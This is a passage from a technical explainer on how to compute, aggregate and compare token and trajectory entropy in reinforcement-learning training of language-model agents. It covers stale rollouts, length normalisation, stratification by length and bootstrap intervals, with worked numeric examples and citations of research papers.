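Stale rollouts, sampled from an older version of the policy, can produce an estimate that is higher or lower than the entropy of both the old and current policies. Suppose the search agent searched with probability 0.5 when the rollouts were collected and now searches with probability 0.8. Under the current policy, the token entropies sum to 0.500 nats for rollouts that answered and 1.887 for those that searched. Because the old policy produced the two kinds equally often, the average is 1.193 nats. The true entropy rose from 1.386 nats before the update to 1.609 after it, but the estimate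 makes it appear to have fallen.

Amini and colleagues correct for this in KL estimation by weighting each rollout by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the example, the weights are 0.4 for answering and 1.6 for searching, and the weighted average is 1.609, the correct value. For long trajectories, however, the weights become unmanageable. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely than before, the rollout's weight is about 21,000, so it is usually better to measure entropy on fresh rollouts.

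Finally, the inference engine and the trainer can compute different token probabilities even with the same weights and settings, because their arithmetic differs. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the two sets of probabilities agreed closely early in training but diverged as the policy sharpened. The mismatch is therefore largest when entropy is lowest and small errors matter most, so all the points on an entropy curve should be computed with the same program.

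### Cheaper substitutes

To decide which failed tool calls to retry, Kang and colleagues measured uncertainty using confidence rather than computing exact entropy. They defined confidence as the average probability the policy gave to the tokens it sampled in the tool call. To justify this choice, they compared confidence with exact entropy at tool-call positions in failed rollouts. High confidence corresponded to low entropy, with a Pearson correlation of 0.843 and a rank correlation of 0.835.

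That is good support for using confidence to follow a trend over a training run, since each data point was the average for one training step. It is weaker support for ranking individual tool calls within a step, which is how the method uses confidence, because two measures can rise and fall together over a run and still rank single calls differently. Separately, when Kang and colleagues randomly chose which calls to retry instead of using confidence, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 53.9% to 51.0%. This shows that confidence is useful for choosing which calls to retry, but it could be useful for that without closely matching entropy.

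Average confidence can also be the same for distributions with different entropies. A token drawn from the distribution 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 has an average probability of 0.52, as does a token drawn from 0.6, 0.4, but the entropies are 0.94 and 0.67 nats. Mean surprisal is the better low-compute measure for tracking entropy over a run. It requires no extra computation from the engine, which returns the same probabilities either way, and with matched settings it estimates entropy without bias.

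Wang, Cui and colleagues discuss a different confidence measure, based on the most likely token instead of the sampled one. They point out that it ignores how the remaining probability is spread. If the top token has probability 0.5, the other half might belong to one alternative or be shared equally by 1,000. The top-token confidence is the same in both cases, but the entropy is 0.69 nats in the first and 4.15 nats in the second.

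They also criticise entropy because it differs by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, between a certain prediction and an even choice between two tokens. They call this difference negligible next to the maximum of nearly 12 nats for a 152,000-token vocabulary, which assumes that the maximum is a sensible yardstick. For a policy that averages 0.2 nats per token, a difference of 0.69 is large, and it could reflect the agent's choice between two kettles.

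The confidence formula averages −ln p over the j most likely tokens, so whether a higher value means more or less certainty depends on j. With j = 1, the value is 0.36 for the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and 1.39 for four equally likely tokens, so a higher value means less certainty. With j = 4, the values are 1.82 and 1.39, so a higher value means more certainty. The training method combines this measure with entropy after rescaling both by their minimum and maximum within the trajectory. The result may be useful for deciding when to stop reasoning, but it is no longer in nats and cannot be compared between trajectories.

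### The procedure in code

The pseudocode below computes both estimators so they can be compared. On fresh rollouts with matched settings, the mean surprisal per token and the mean exact entropy per token should agree to within sampling error. With a million tokens like those in the 100-token example, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.001 nats. A gap of 0.05 nats would then suggest a wrong mask, a mismatched temperature, truncation or stale text.

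The code keeps the per-token values because the choice between adding and averaging them comes later. It treats 0 × ln 0 as zero, since tokens given zero probability by truncation would otherwise produce an undefined result.

```
for each rollout sampled from the current policy:
    z = logits(model, tokens, context the model actually saw)
    z = z / sampling_temperature
    z = apply the sampler's top-k and top-p, if it used them

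    for each position t where the policy sampled tokens[t]:
        logp = log_softmax(z[t - 1])       # position t-1 predicts token t
        p    = exp(logp)
        entropy[t]   = -sum(p * logp)      # with 0 * log 0 = 0
        surprisal[t] = -logp[tokens[t]]

    save entropy, surprisal, turn number and prompt for each token
    exact_total   = sum(entropy)
    sampled_total = sum(surprisal)

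trajectory_entropy = mean of exact_total over rollouts
check = mean of all surprisals - mean of all entropies    # near zero
```

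## Adding or averaging over tokens

The procedure above gives one entropy value for each token the model wrote. To log a single number per training step, the software combines these values using an aggregation rule. The choice of rule can determine whether an entropy curve rises or falls, as in the search agent example.

### Four rules applied to one batch

For example, a batch might contain two trajectories, one of 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token and one of 900 tokens with an average of 0.1. The token entropies add up to 50 nats in the first and 90 in the second.

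| Rule | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summed entropy, averaged over trajectories | (50 + 90) / 2 | 70 nats per trajectory |
| Pooled token mean | (50 + 90) / (100 + 900) | 0.14 nats per token |
| Per-trajectory mean | (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.30 nats per token |
| Sum divided by a fixed constant, here 1,000 | (50 + 90) / 2 / 1,000 | 0.07 |

The summed entropy is the estimate of trajectory entropy from the previous sections. The pooled token mean averages the entropy over all tokens in the batch, so the second trajectory has nine times the weight of the first. The per-trajectory mean averages within each trajectory and then across trajectories, so both have the same weight. The two means have the same unit and often the same label in a log, but here one is more than twice the other.

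The gap between them depends on how length and entropy vary together:

pooled token mean = per-trajectory mean + Cov(length, mean entropy of the trajectory) / average length

In this batch the covariance between length and per-token entropy is −80 and the average length is 500, so the pooled mean is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. The pooled mean equals the average of the per-trajectory means if all trajectories have the same length, or if length and per-token entropy are uncorrelated. A widening gap between the two during training is a sign that the relation between length and entropy is changing.

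Training on several processors can accidentally change which of the two means is computed. If each trajectory is on its own processor, the pooled mean on each processor is the mean of one trajectory, and averaging across processors gives 0.30 instead of 0.14. The logged entropy would then depend on how many processors the run used.

The fourth rule divides every sum by a number chosen in advance, such as the maximum response length. The result here is 0.07, which is lower than the average entropy per token in either trajectory, so it shouldn't be read as a per-token entropy. Dividing by a constant only rescales the sums. If the second trajectory grew to 1,800 tokens, still at 0.1 nats each, the average sum would rise from 70 to 115 and the fourth figure from 0.07 to 0.115, an increase of 64% in both. The per-trajectory mean would stay at 0.30, and the pooled mean would drop to 0.12. Dr. GRPO,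 a variant of GRPO, uses a fixed constant in its training loss, but that doesn't necessarily make it a good way to measure entropy.

### More routine text, same decisions

Suppose an agent writes 400 tokens per trajectory. It faces a real choice at 40 of them, each with an entropy of 2.0 nats, equivalent to about seven equally likely options. The other 360 are routine, such as file paths it has already used or the closing brackets of a command, and have an entropy of 0.1 nats each. Training then teaches the agent to restate its findings and check its work at greater length. It makes the same 40 choices with the same uncertainty, but now writes 1,560 routine tokens.

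| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tokens | 40 at 2.0 nats | 40 at 2.0 nats |
| Routine tokens | 360 at 0.1 nats | 1,560 at 0.1 nats |
| Summed entropy (nats) | 116 | 236 |
| Mean entropy (nats per token) | 0.29 | 0.1475 |
| Decision tokens' share of the sum | 69% | 34% |

The sum doubles and the mean halves, although every decision is as uncertain as before. Someone plotting the sum might conclude that the agent had become much less certain, and someone plotting the mean might conclude that it had become more confident. Both numbers are correct. The 1,200 extra tokens, at 0.1 nats each, add 120 nats of variation in wording, so the policy spreads its probability over a larger number of complete texts. A token picked at random is also more predictable. The mistake is to treat either number as a measure of uncertainty in the decisions.

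For these two kinds of token, the mean entropy is 0.1 + 1.9 × (fraction of tokens that are decisions). The whole change in the mean comes from that fraction falling from 10% to 2.5%.

Dilution also makes changes at decision tokens harder to see. If the entropy at every decision token fell from 2.0 to 1.0 nats, the mean would drop by 34% in the short trajectory but only 17% in the long one. In the long trajectory, a rise in the entropy at each routine token from 0.1 to about 0.126 nats would cancel that drop in both the mean and the sum, so adding instead of averaging doesn't solve the problem.

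Real text is at least as uneven as the example. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, generated on competition mathematics. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% exceeded 0.672 nats. The lower half therefore contributes less than 4% of the summed entropy but makes up half of the token count used to calculate the mean. The most uncertain tokens included "wait", "however" and "suppose", and the most predictable were often word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

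Some evidence suggests that agents follow the same pattern at the level of turns. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) looked at fork steps, where an agent makes a critical decision such as switching from scanning to verification. In 79.2% of cases, the fork step had a higher mean token entropy than its whole trajectory. The exceptions mostly came from short trajectories or easy queries.

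High entropy and importance are still different properties. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) calls a turn critical if the choice of action changes the distribution of the final reward, and routine if it does not. For a coding agent, deciding which file to patch is critical. Once the agent has decided to inspect the test failures, it can run the full test suite, run only the failing test or read a saved log, and the choice barely affects its chance of solving the task. If it picked each option with equal probability, the entropy of that choice would be 1.10 nats. The example in the table avoids this complication because every uncertain token in it is a decision.

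The "signal dilution" that Pernot and Retault prove is also a different effect from the one in the table. It concerns training updates. Because GRPO gives every turn the same advantage, routine turns add noise to the update but no signal on average. Under their assumptions, GRPO's disadvantage relative to scoring each turn separately grows as one over the square root of the fraction of critical turns. In the table, the amount by which mean entropy exceeds the routine level is directly proportional to the fraction of decision tokens, so when that fraction falls to a quarter of its value, the excess falls from 0.19 to 0.0475 nats.

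### Measuring the decision tokens separately

One remedy is to report the entropy of the uncertain tokens alone, but the length problem can return, depending on how those tokens are selected. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) selects a fixed share of each trajectory, for example the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy. Its stated reason is that a fixed cut-off in nats would stop selecting tokens as the policy became more confident. This makes sense for choosing tokens for special treatment in training, which is the paper's purpose.

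Averaging over a fixed share of tokens can mislead when tracking uncertainty. In the example, the top 10% before training is exactly the 40 decision tokens, with a mean of 2.0 nats. After training, it is 160 tokens, 120 of them routine, and the mean falls to 0.575 nats. A cut-off at 1 nat, like the one for "decision points" in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, gives 2.0 nats both times. But if the entropy of every decision token fell from 2.0 to 0.9 nats, no tokens would be above the cut-off and there would be nothing to average. Logging the number of selected tokens alongside their entropy would reveal this.

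Another option is to mark the uncertain positions once, in a fixed set of texts, and recompute the entropy at those positions as training proceeds. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* gives some reason to think the marks would stay useful. After 1,360 training steps, the top fifth of positions by entropy for a 14-billion-parameter model still overlapped by about 87% with those for its starting version. But the texts no longer come from the current policy, so the result leaves out any change in which situations the policy reaches.

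Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, tested several aggregation rules by using them to select training data. They ranked worked solutions to mathematics problems by each measure, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on the top 20% of each ranking, and measured the resulting models' accuracy on seven sets of problems. The table lists these accuracies beside the value each measure would take in the example.

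| Measure used for ranking | Example, before | Example, after | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.29 | 0.1475 | 25.48% |
| Mean over the top 0.5% of tokens | 2.0 | 2.0 | 25.96% |
| Sum over tokens above a fixed cut-off | 80 | 80 | 28.47% |
| Length alone | 400 | 1,600 | 29.05% |
| Sum over all tokens | 116 | 236 | 29.23% |
| Sum over the top 0.5% of tokens | 4 | 16 | 31.34% |

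(The cut-off in the third row is 1.6 nats, the value they give as an example. A random 20% of the solutions gave 23.86%, and the full dataset 31.83%.)

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of the averages to dilution by low-entropy tokens, but length seems to explain their figures better. Averaging over only the top 0.5% of tokens removes nearly all the dilution, yet it gains just half a point over the ordinary mean. Ranking by length alone gains 3.6 points and does almost as well as the sum over all tokens. The sum over the top 0.5% beats length by 2.3 points, so entropy also contributes. But in the example this sum quadruples although no decision has changed, because 0.5% of a longer trajectory is more tokens. It would therefore be a poor way to track how uncertain an agent's decisions are, though it may be a good way to find useful training data.

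With agents, the same choice comes up when combining scores across turns. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) writes many existing rules as a weighted average over steps. Equal weights give the ordinary mean, and putting all the weight on the last step scores only that step. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) scores only the tokens in the tool call or the message to the user, then compares the mean over turns with the scores of the least confident turn, the first turn and the last turn. Scoring only the action keeps reasoning text from diluting the score, but it misses any choice the agent made while reasoning, as when the agent decides on a kettle before it clicks.

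The best weights seem to depend on what one wants to predict. *GRUET* (2026) plotted uncertainty by turn for a Qwen model on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. Failed trajectories were usually more uncertain than successful ones, especially in the first tenth and the last quarter, so it proposes averaging over only the beginning or the end. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) computed semantic entropy at each step of a solution and found that the plain mean predicted the solution's novelty better than the minimum or maximum. On practical problem-solving tasks, the correlation with novelty rankings averaged 0.41 in magnitude for the mean, 0.27 for the minimum and 0.23 for the maximum. For one of the four models, however, the maximum did better than the mean. The mean may suit novelty because novelty accumulates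 across a whole solution, whereas one bad step can ruin a software repair.

### The argument over length normalisation

Researchers who estimate the uncertainty of generated text debated whether to add or average over tokens before plots of policy entropy became standard in language-model training. They wanted a score that would identify unreliable outputs, but raw sums identified long outputs instead.

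Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, studied ensembles of models for machine translation and speech recognition. They observed that distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than distributions over short ones, so they divided each sequence's total by its length to make sequences of different lengths comparable. This gives an entropy rate in nats per token, and averaging it over sampled sequences gives the per-trajectory mean.

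Their main evidence for this came from scoring each measure by how well it ranked outputs from worst to best, where 0 means no better than a random order and 100 means a perfect one. Dividing the entropy by length raised the score from 20.2 to 29.9 on English-to-German translation, and from 6.3 to 57.9 on AMI, a set of recorded meetings.

They also tested whether the measures could detect unfamiliar inputs, such as French sentences given to a system that expects English. The score is the chance, in percent, that an unfamiliar input is rated more uncertain than an ordinary one, so 50 is no better than guessing. For French, entropy scored 63.7 without length normalisation and 27.1 with it, so the normalised measure usually rated the French input as more certain. The system often copied the foreign text. Malinin and Gales suggest that a longer sentence is more likely to contain a token the models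 fail to copy, and that dividing by length hides the high uncertainty at that token. If so, this is the same dilution as in the agent example. They call French the only exception, although their entropy score for German input also fell slightly, from 44.9 to 40.8.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), who introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret length normalisation as an assertion that the expected uncertainty of a response does not depend on its length. They accept that this is sometimes approximately true, but note that dividing by length has little theoretical justification despite its practical success.

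The assumption is reasonable when length depends only on how the choices happen to be written. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?*, trained a model to choose which of four genomics tools to use, which gives 16 possible combinations. The model writes each combination as a string of 5 to 13 tokens, and the shortest string means "no tools". If every token had a probability of 0.9, the shortest string would have a probability of 0.59 and the longest 0.25, so comparing raw probabilities would favour using no tools simply because that string is shorter. The researchers compare the average log-probability per token instead. These adjusted scores define a new policy, which differs from the model's actual probabilities of writing the strings, and the researchers distinguish between the two.

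For agents, the assumption can fail in either direction. If an agent compares ten products instead of five, with the same uncertainty at each comparison, it has more ways to act, but its mean entropy stays the same. If it only writes more routine text, its mean entropy falls even though its decisions haven't changed. Length can also be evidence of difficulty. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of TriviaQA, a quiz dataset whose reference answers are usually one word or a short phrase, so a long answer may well be more uncertain. Length normalisation had no effect on TriviaQA, because nearly all the answers were short, but it had a large effect on CoQA, where lengths varied more.

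Later results also depend on the task. *TokUR* (2025) found that dividing by length consistently made both its own score and a plain log-likelihood score worse at detecting incorrect reasoning on three mathematics datasets. Simply treating shorter answers as more trustworthy did nearly as well as more elaborate methods. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers, where raw probabilities become extremely small. On short answers to questions about images, the choice made little difference.

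Another drawback of normalisation is that length-normalised scores are not a probability distribution, as *MARS* (2024) points out. For the search agent that searches half the time, the normalised scores are 0.5 for the answer and √0.125, or 0.354, for each of the four two-token searches. They add up to 1.91 rather than 1. For the same reason, raising *e* to the mean entropy does not give an effective number of trajectories, although raising it to the summed entropy does.

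### Subtracting the effect of length

The agent example also shows why division is usually the wrong correction. Each decision token has 1.9 nats more than a routine one, and 40 × 1.9 = 76, so:

summed entropy = 76 + 0.1 × length

mean entropy = 0.1 + 76 / length

Dividing total entropy by length removes the effect of length only if the first term is zero, meaning that entropy accumulates at a constant rate. Otherwise, dividing turns a total that rises with length into an average that falls with length.

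Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found this reversal in practice in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, where total surprisal rose with length and mean token entropy fell. They fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from length, then use the residual (the actual score minus the predicted one). In the agent example, the trajectories before and after training lie on the same line, so both residuals are zero. Zero is correct if we want to know whether the agent is unusually uncertain for the amount it wrote.

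The correction often helped. For German-to-English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the ranking score for mean token entropy from 0.48 to 0.56, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Removing all dependence on length makes sense for translation, because the source text's length largely determines output length, and quality barely depends on output length.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, longer answers were more often wrong, and removing the effect of length entirely would discard that information. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and also subtract the predicted quality. Longer answers then count as more uncertain to the extent that they are less likely to be right. This raised the score from 0.34 to 0.40, but part of the gain may come from length itself, because the second line uses labelled answers. On news summaries, the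 same procedure lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.35.

They warn that a straight line may be inadequate for dialogue or multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can follow different patterns in different phases. They also did not test agents. Residuals average zero over the data used to fit the line, so they can rank responses by uncertainty but cannot measure how uncertain a policy is overall.

### What adding does not tell you

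*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) examines the practice of multiplying an agent's confidence in each step to estimate its reliability over the whole trajectory. The chain rule that justifies adding token entropies does not justify this calculation. With ten steps, each correct 95% of the time, the product is about 60%. But if all the errors occur in the same 5% of trajectories, the true success rate is 95%. The product can therefore be wrong even if the confidence in each step is well calibrated.

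Overconfidence at individual steps has the opposite effect on the product, and small errors accumulate. On short chains of questions, this effect dominated, so the product overestimated reliability. On longer household tasks in ALFWorld, the dependence between steps also mattered. A summed entropy of 116 nats therefore measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over trajectories, but not how many of those trajectories would succeed.

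### Which question each number answers

| Quantity | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Summed entropy, averaged over trajectories | How widely does the policy spread its probability over complete trajectories? |
| Pooled token mean | How uncertain is the policy at a token drawn at random from the whole batch? |
| Per-trajectory mean | How uncertain is it at a random token of a randomly chosen trajectory? |
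| Sum divided by a fixed constant | The same question as the sum, in different units |
| Entropy at marked decision tokens | How uncertain is the policy at the choices someone has decided to track? |
| Residual after fitting a line to length | Is this trajectory more uncertain than others of its length? |

The first four can be calculated from the saved values alone. The last two also require a judgement about which tokens are decisions or which trajectories make a fair comparison. If a log contains the average entropy sum and the average length, dividing the sum by the length gives the pooled token mean, but the per-trajectory mean requires the sum and length of each trajectory.

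## Comparing trajectories of different lengths

Averaging entropy over tokens does not make long and short trajectories comparable, because in practice mean entropy is related to length. The direction of that relationship depends on the model, the task and the software that runs the agent.

### What researchers have measured

*PEAR* (Huang, Lu and Zhang, 2025) plots mean token entropy against response length for a range of reasoning models, averaging over four sets of mathematics problems. Models with higher mean entropy wrote longer responses, and the pattern was clearest among models from the same series. The paper gives no correlation coefficient. Each point is an average for a whole model, so the plot can't show whether any one model has higher entropy in its longer responses.

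Part of the pattern may come from the share of thinking tokens in each response. Huang and colleagues also found much higher entropy in the thinking phase than in the final answer. Suppose thinking tokens average 0.4 nats, answer tokens average 0.1, and every answer is 400 tokens long. The mean rises from 0.28 nats with 600 thinking tokens to 0.37 with 3,600, although neither phase has become more uncertain. Length had the opposite effect in the earlier decision-token example, where extra routine text lowered the mean.

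*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* makes a more controlled comparison, between each longer correct response and the shortest correct response to the same problem. The responses came from a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which generated 16 for each competition problem.

| Problem set | Difference in mean token entropy (nats) | Difference in 90th-percentile token entropy (nats) |
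| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME25 | +0.066 | +0.160 |
| AIME24 | +0.031 | +0.092 |
| AMC | +0.056 | +0.133 |

Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain these gaps. The 90th percentile rises by more than the mean, so the longer responses differ most at their uncertain tokens. The paper gives no error bars. Up to 15 differences share one reference response, and each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the pairs provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

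*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern with a score for token confidence. Longer responses tended to be less confident in all five reasoning models, with correlations between the score and response length ranging from −0.227 to −0.415. Length and confidence therefore shared only 5% to 17% of their variance (the squared correlation).

Fine-tuning can change how entropy per token varies with response length. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compares base models with fine-tuned versions on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and story writing. For each prompt, the paper correlates response length with the entropy rate, which is the uncertainty about a text of a given length divided by that length, and then averages the correlations over prompts. Base models often had negative correlations,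 meaning that their longer responses were more predictable per token. Fine-tuning mostly moved the correlation towards positive values, even when total entropy fell. A length correction fitted to a model before training may therefore be wrong for the same model afterwards.

For agents, the harness (the software that builds the prompts, runs the tools and manages the history) matters too. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT on image-based questions from MMMU-Pro with three harnesses and with none.

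| Set-up | Wrong trajectories, compared with correct ones |
| --- | --- |
| No harness (a single response) | A tail of long trajectories with low mean entropy |
| OpenCode | A tail of long trajectories with low mean entropy |
| OpenClaw | Substantial overlap in length and entropy |
| ZeroClaw | Higher mean entropy |

The model is the same in every row, so the reversal must come from the harnesses or from the data. Token counts were incomplete for OpenClaw and ZeroClaw on this benchmark, and the entropies were calculated from the rescaled probabilities of only the top tokens, which leaves out any uncertainty among the other tokens.

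Evidence from another benchmark suggests that repetition is not the main cause of the long, low-entropy failures, although text does become easier to predict once it has appeared several times. Zhou and colleagues found repetitive cycles in 33.3% of the wrong Gemma trajectories they labelled under ZeroClaw and 19.0% under OpenCode. If repetition were the main cause, we would expect the opposite order.

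Averaging therefore doesn't remove the link with length, and no single correction will work everywhere, because the sign of the link varies.

### A procedure for two checkpoints or agents

Comparing two policies starts with running both on the same prompts, with several rollouts per prompt, because a change in the mix of problems can otherwise look like a change in the policy. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. *DLER* (2025) compared models on shared prompts by sampling 16 responses to each AIME 2024 question from a reasoning model and from two versions trained to reason more briefly. One of these versions had fewer high-entropy tokens than the original and the other had slightly more, so training for brevity did not determine the direction of the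 change.

A useful minimum to report for entropy and length is the average summed entropy, the pooled and per-trajectory means, the median length, the number of turns and the share of trajectories that hit a limit. A trajectory that hits a limit is missing the entropy of whatever the model would have written next. A large gap between the two means is a reason to look for a few very long trajectories. Zhou and colleagues found an extreme case when counting steps. Tool use made up 61.0% of all steps in 75 wrong trajectories but only 1.3% when each trajectory had equal weight, because all of the tool use came from a single trajectory.

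**Match or stratify by length.** Matching pairs each trajectory with one of similar length from the other policy on the same prompt. Stratifying sorts trajectories into length bands and compares the policies within each band. Suppose two checkpoints give these results:

| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short trajectories | 80% of the total, mean 0.20 nats | 20% of the total, mean 0.18 nats |
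| Long trajectories | 20% of the total, mean 0.40 nats | 80% of the total, mean 0.36 nats |
| Per-trajectory mean | 0.240 nats | 0.324 nats |
| Per-trajectory mean at the old mix of lengths | 0.240 nats | 0.216 nats |

The overall mean rises by 35%, although it falls by 10% within each band. Both results are correct, and a report should include both.

The bands can be set by token count, to compare responses of similar length, or by each policy's own distribution of lengths, to compare responses that are equally unusual for their policy. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) takes the second approach, sorting each model's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest, while QwQ-32B's declined much less. An unusually long response is therefore a stronger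 sign of a wrong answer from DeepSeek-R1 than from QwQ-32B.

Lengths also need a per-prompt scale if the prompts vary widely in difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) takes each response's length, subtracts the mean length of the correct responses to the same question, and divides by the standard deviation of those correct responses' lengths. A 2,000-token response can then count as long for an easy question and short for a hard one.

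**Plotting entropy by position and by turn makes it easier to compare policies whose trajectories differ in length.** *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5's uncertainty fell over the course of a response to school mathematics problems, whether or not the answer was correct. If two policies follow the same curve of this kind but stop at different points, their means will differ. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) used a separate model to score reasoning about agent tasks. On familiar benchmarks, they predicted difficulty better when they added measures of the curve's shape, such as slope and spread, to the mean entropy.

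These plots can be misleading because only long trajectories reach the later turns. Suppose half the trajectories last four turns at 0.3 nats per token and half last ten turns at 0.1. The average curve stays at 0.2 for four turns and then drops to 0.1, although entropy is constant within every trajectory. Plotting a separate curve for each length band avoids this. Plots of mean entropy against the total number of tool calls, such as those in *AlphaDiana*, also use a different set of trajectories at each point, so they don't show how entropy changes within a single trajectory.

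It helps to report mean entropy and token count separately for reasoning and action tokens. A longer thinking phase can raise the overall mean even when the mean for each kind stays the same, as in the 0.28 and 0.37 example.

**Bootstrap over prompts.** Because prompts are the independent units, the bootstrap should resample whole prompts. Zhou and colleagues resampled whole problems 10,000 times when checking their error labels, keeping all the attempts at a problem together. The same method works for entropy:

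```
for each prompt x:
    d[x] = mean entropy over new rollouts of x
           - mean entropy over old rollouts of x

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw as many prompts as before, with replacement
    record the average of d over the drawn prompts

interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the recorded averages
```

This code gives an interval for the per-trajectory mean when every prompt has the same number of rollouts. For the pooled token mean, each repetition should divide the total entropy of the drawn prompts by their total token count.

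### Splitting a change in the sum

Summed entropy is length multiplied by mean entropy, so a change in the sum splits into two parts:

change in sum = change in length × average of the two means + change in mean × average of the two lengths

In the decision-token example, training takes the trajectory from 400 tokens at 0.29 nats to 1,600 tokens at 0.1475 nats.

| Part | Calculation | Result (nats) |
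| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 1,200 × 0.21875 | +262.5 |
| Per-token entropy | −0.1425 × 1,000 | −142.5 |
| Total | 236 − 116 | +120 |

Using the averages is a convention. The old mean and the new length give +348 and −228, while the new mean and the old length give +177 and −57. All three splits add up to +120. The averaged version treats the two checkpoints symmetrically, so swapping them only reverses the signs. For a whole batch, the formula needs the average length and the pooled token mean, because their product is the average summed entropy. Averaging the per-trajectory means instead would leave a remainder whenever length and entropy are correlated.

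The per-token part can be negative even when no decision has become more certain. In this example every decision is as uncertain as before, and the −142.5 comes only from the larger share of routine tokens. Applying the split separately to reasoning and action tokens removes the part of this effect caused by a change in the proportion of the two.

The split above accounts for a difference between two policies. Cheng and colleagues instead describe how one policy spreads its probability, by dividing its trajectory entropy into uncertainty about length and uncertainty about content once the length is known. In the extreme case of the model that can only write "very" or stop, all the uncertainty is about length.

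### When uncertainty causes the length

Controlling for length can remove a real effect. An agent that doubts its answer may check it again, which makes the trajectory longer. Comparing that trajectory only with other long ones discards some of the evidence of doubt. Suppose the new checkpoint in the table writes more long trajectories because it is less sure of its first answer. The rise from 0.240 to 0.324 nats includes that effect, and the adjusted figure of 0.216 leaves it out. If the trajectories are instead longer because a new prompt asks for a written summary, the adjusted figure is more useful.

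*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* models how uncertainty could make responses longer. It defines the effective number of options, B, as *e* raised to the token entropy, and assumes that the language model starts another round of checking with probability 1 − exp(−αB), where α is a positive constant. The expected number of extra rounds is then exp(αB) − 1. With α = 0.2 and 100 tokens per round, two equally likely options lead to about 49 extra tokens and four lead to about 123. The derivation assumes the link between entropy and length, so it describes a possible mechanism but doesn't test it. *ARES* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which generation alternates between uncertain reasoning and predictable writing, and cannot stop during reasoning. It also reports that the number of high-entropy tokens grew roughly in step with response length.

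Training experiments suggest a link between entropy and length but don't establish its cause. Huang and colleagues reduced the reward for correct answers when mean entropy was higher in the thinking phase than in the final answer. The reward had no length term, yet responses became 37.8% to 59.4% shorter, compared with 8.2% to 11.8% under ordinary GRPO. Uncertainty may lead to more writing, or low-entropy responses may merely tend to be short, in which case rewarding one property would select for the other.

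*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* penalises high-entropy tokens late in long correct answers. This cut the average MATH-500 response from 3,917 tokens to 2,103. Penalising the same number of randomly chosen tokens cut it further, to 1,734, but accuracy was 88.5% instead of 91.7%. The shortening alone therefore does not show that high-entropy tokens made the responses long.

Length can also indicate whether an answer is correct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used length alone to separate correct from incorrect answers. Its score reached 0.965 on AMC problems, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In all eight models, however, the score fell by 0.079 to 0.220 outside the original domain. A length adjustment may therefore discard a useful signal on one set of tasks and fit poorly on another.

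Changing the length directly is more informative than matching, which *U-Space* (2026) notes "remains observational". The paper's experiment keeps the question and answer fixed and lengthens the reasoning without adding information that should change the model's certainty. Some uncertainty scores rose and others fell, depending on how they aggregated the tokens. The same test can show how much an entropy measure responds to length alone, but not why a policy writes more, so a comparison should report both the unadjusted and adjusted differences.

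### Checking the units in a published comparison

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents trained with reinforcement learning take actions that are unlikely under their base model. The paper takes recorded actions from both models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and calculates each action's surprisal under the base model. The mean was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. The paper calls this measure "per-token", but its formula adds the surprisals of all the tokens in an action without dividing by the number of tokens.

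The figures must be in nats per action, as the formula says, because they are too large to be in nats per token. The study trains Qwen3 models, and a uniform guess over their vocabulary has a surprisal of ln 152,000, or 11.93 nats per token. If 12.20 were a per-token figure, the base model would predict the trained model's actions worse than a uniform guess. A per-token value of 10.25 is even less plausible, because the base model would then give the tokens in its own actions a typical probability of about 1 in 28,000, and its commands would be close to random text.

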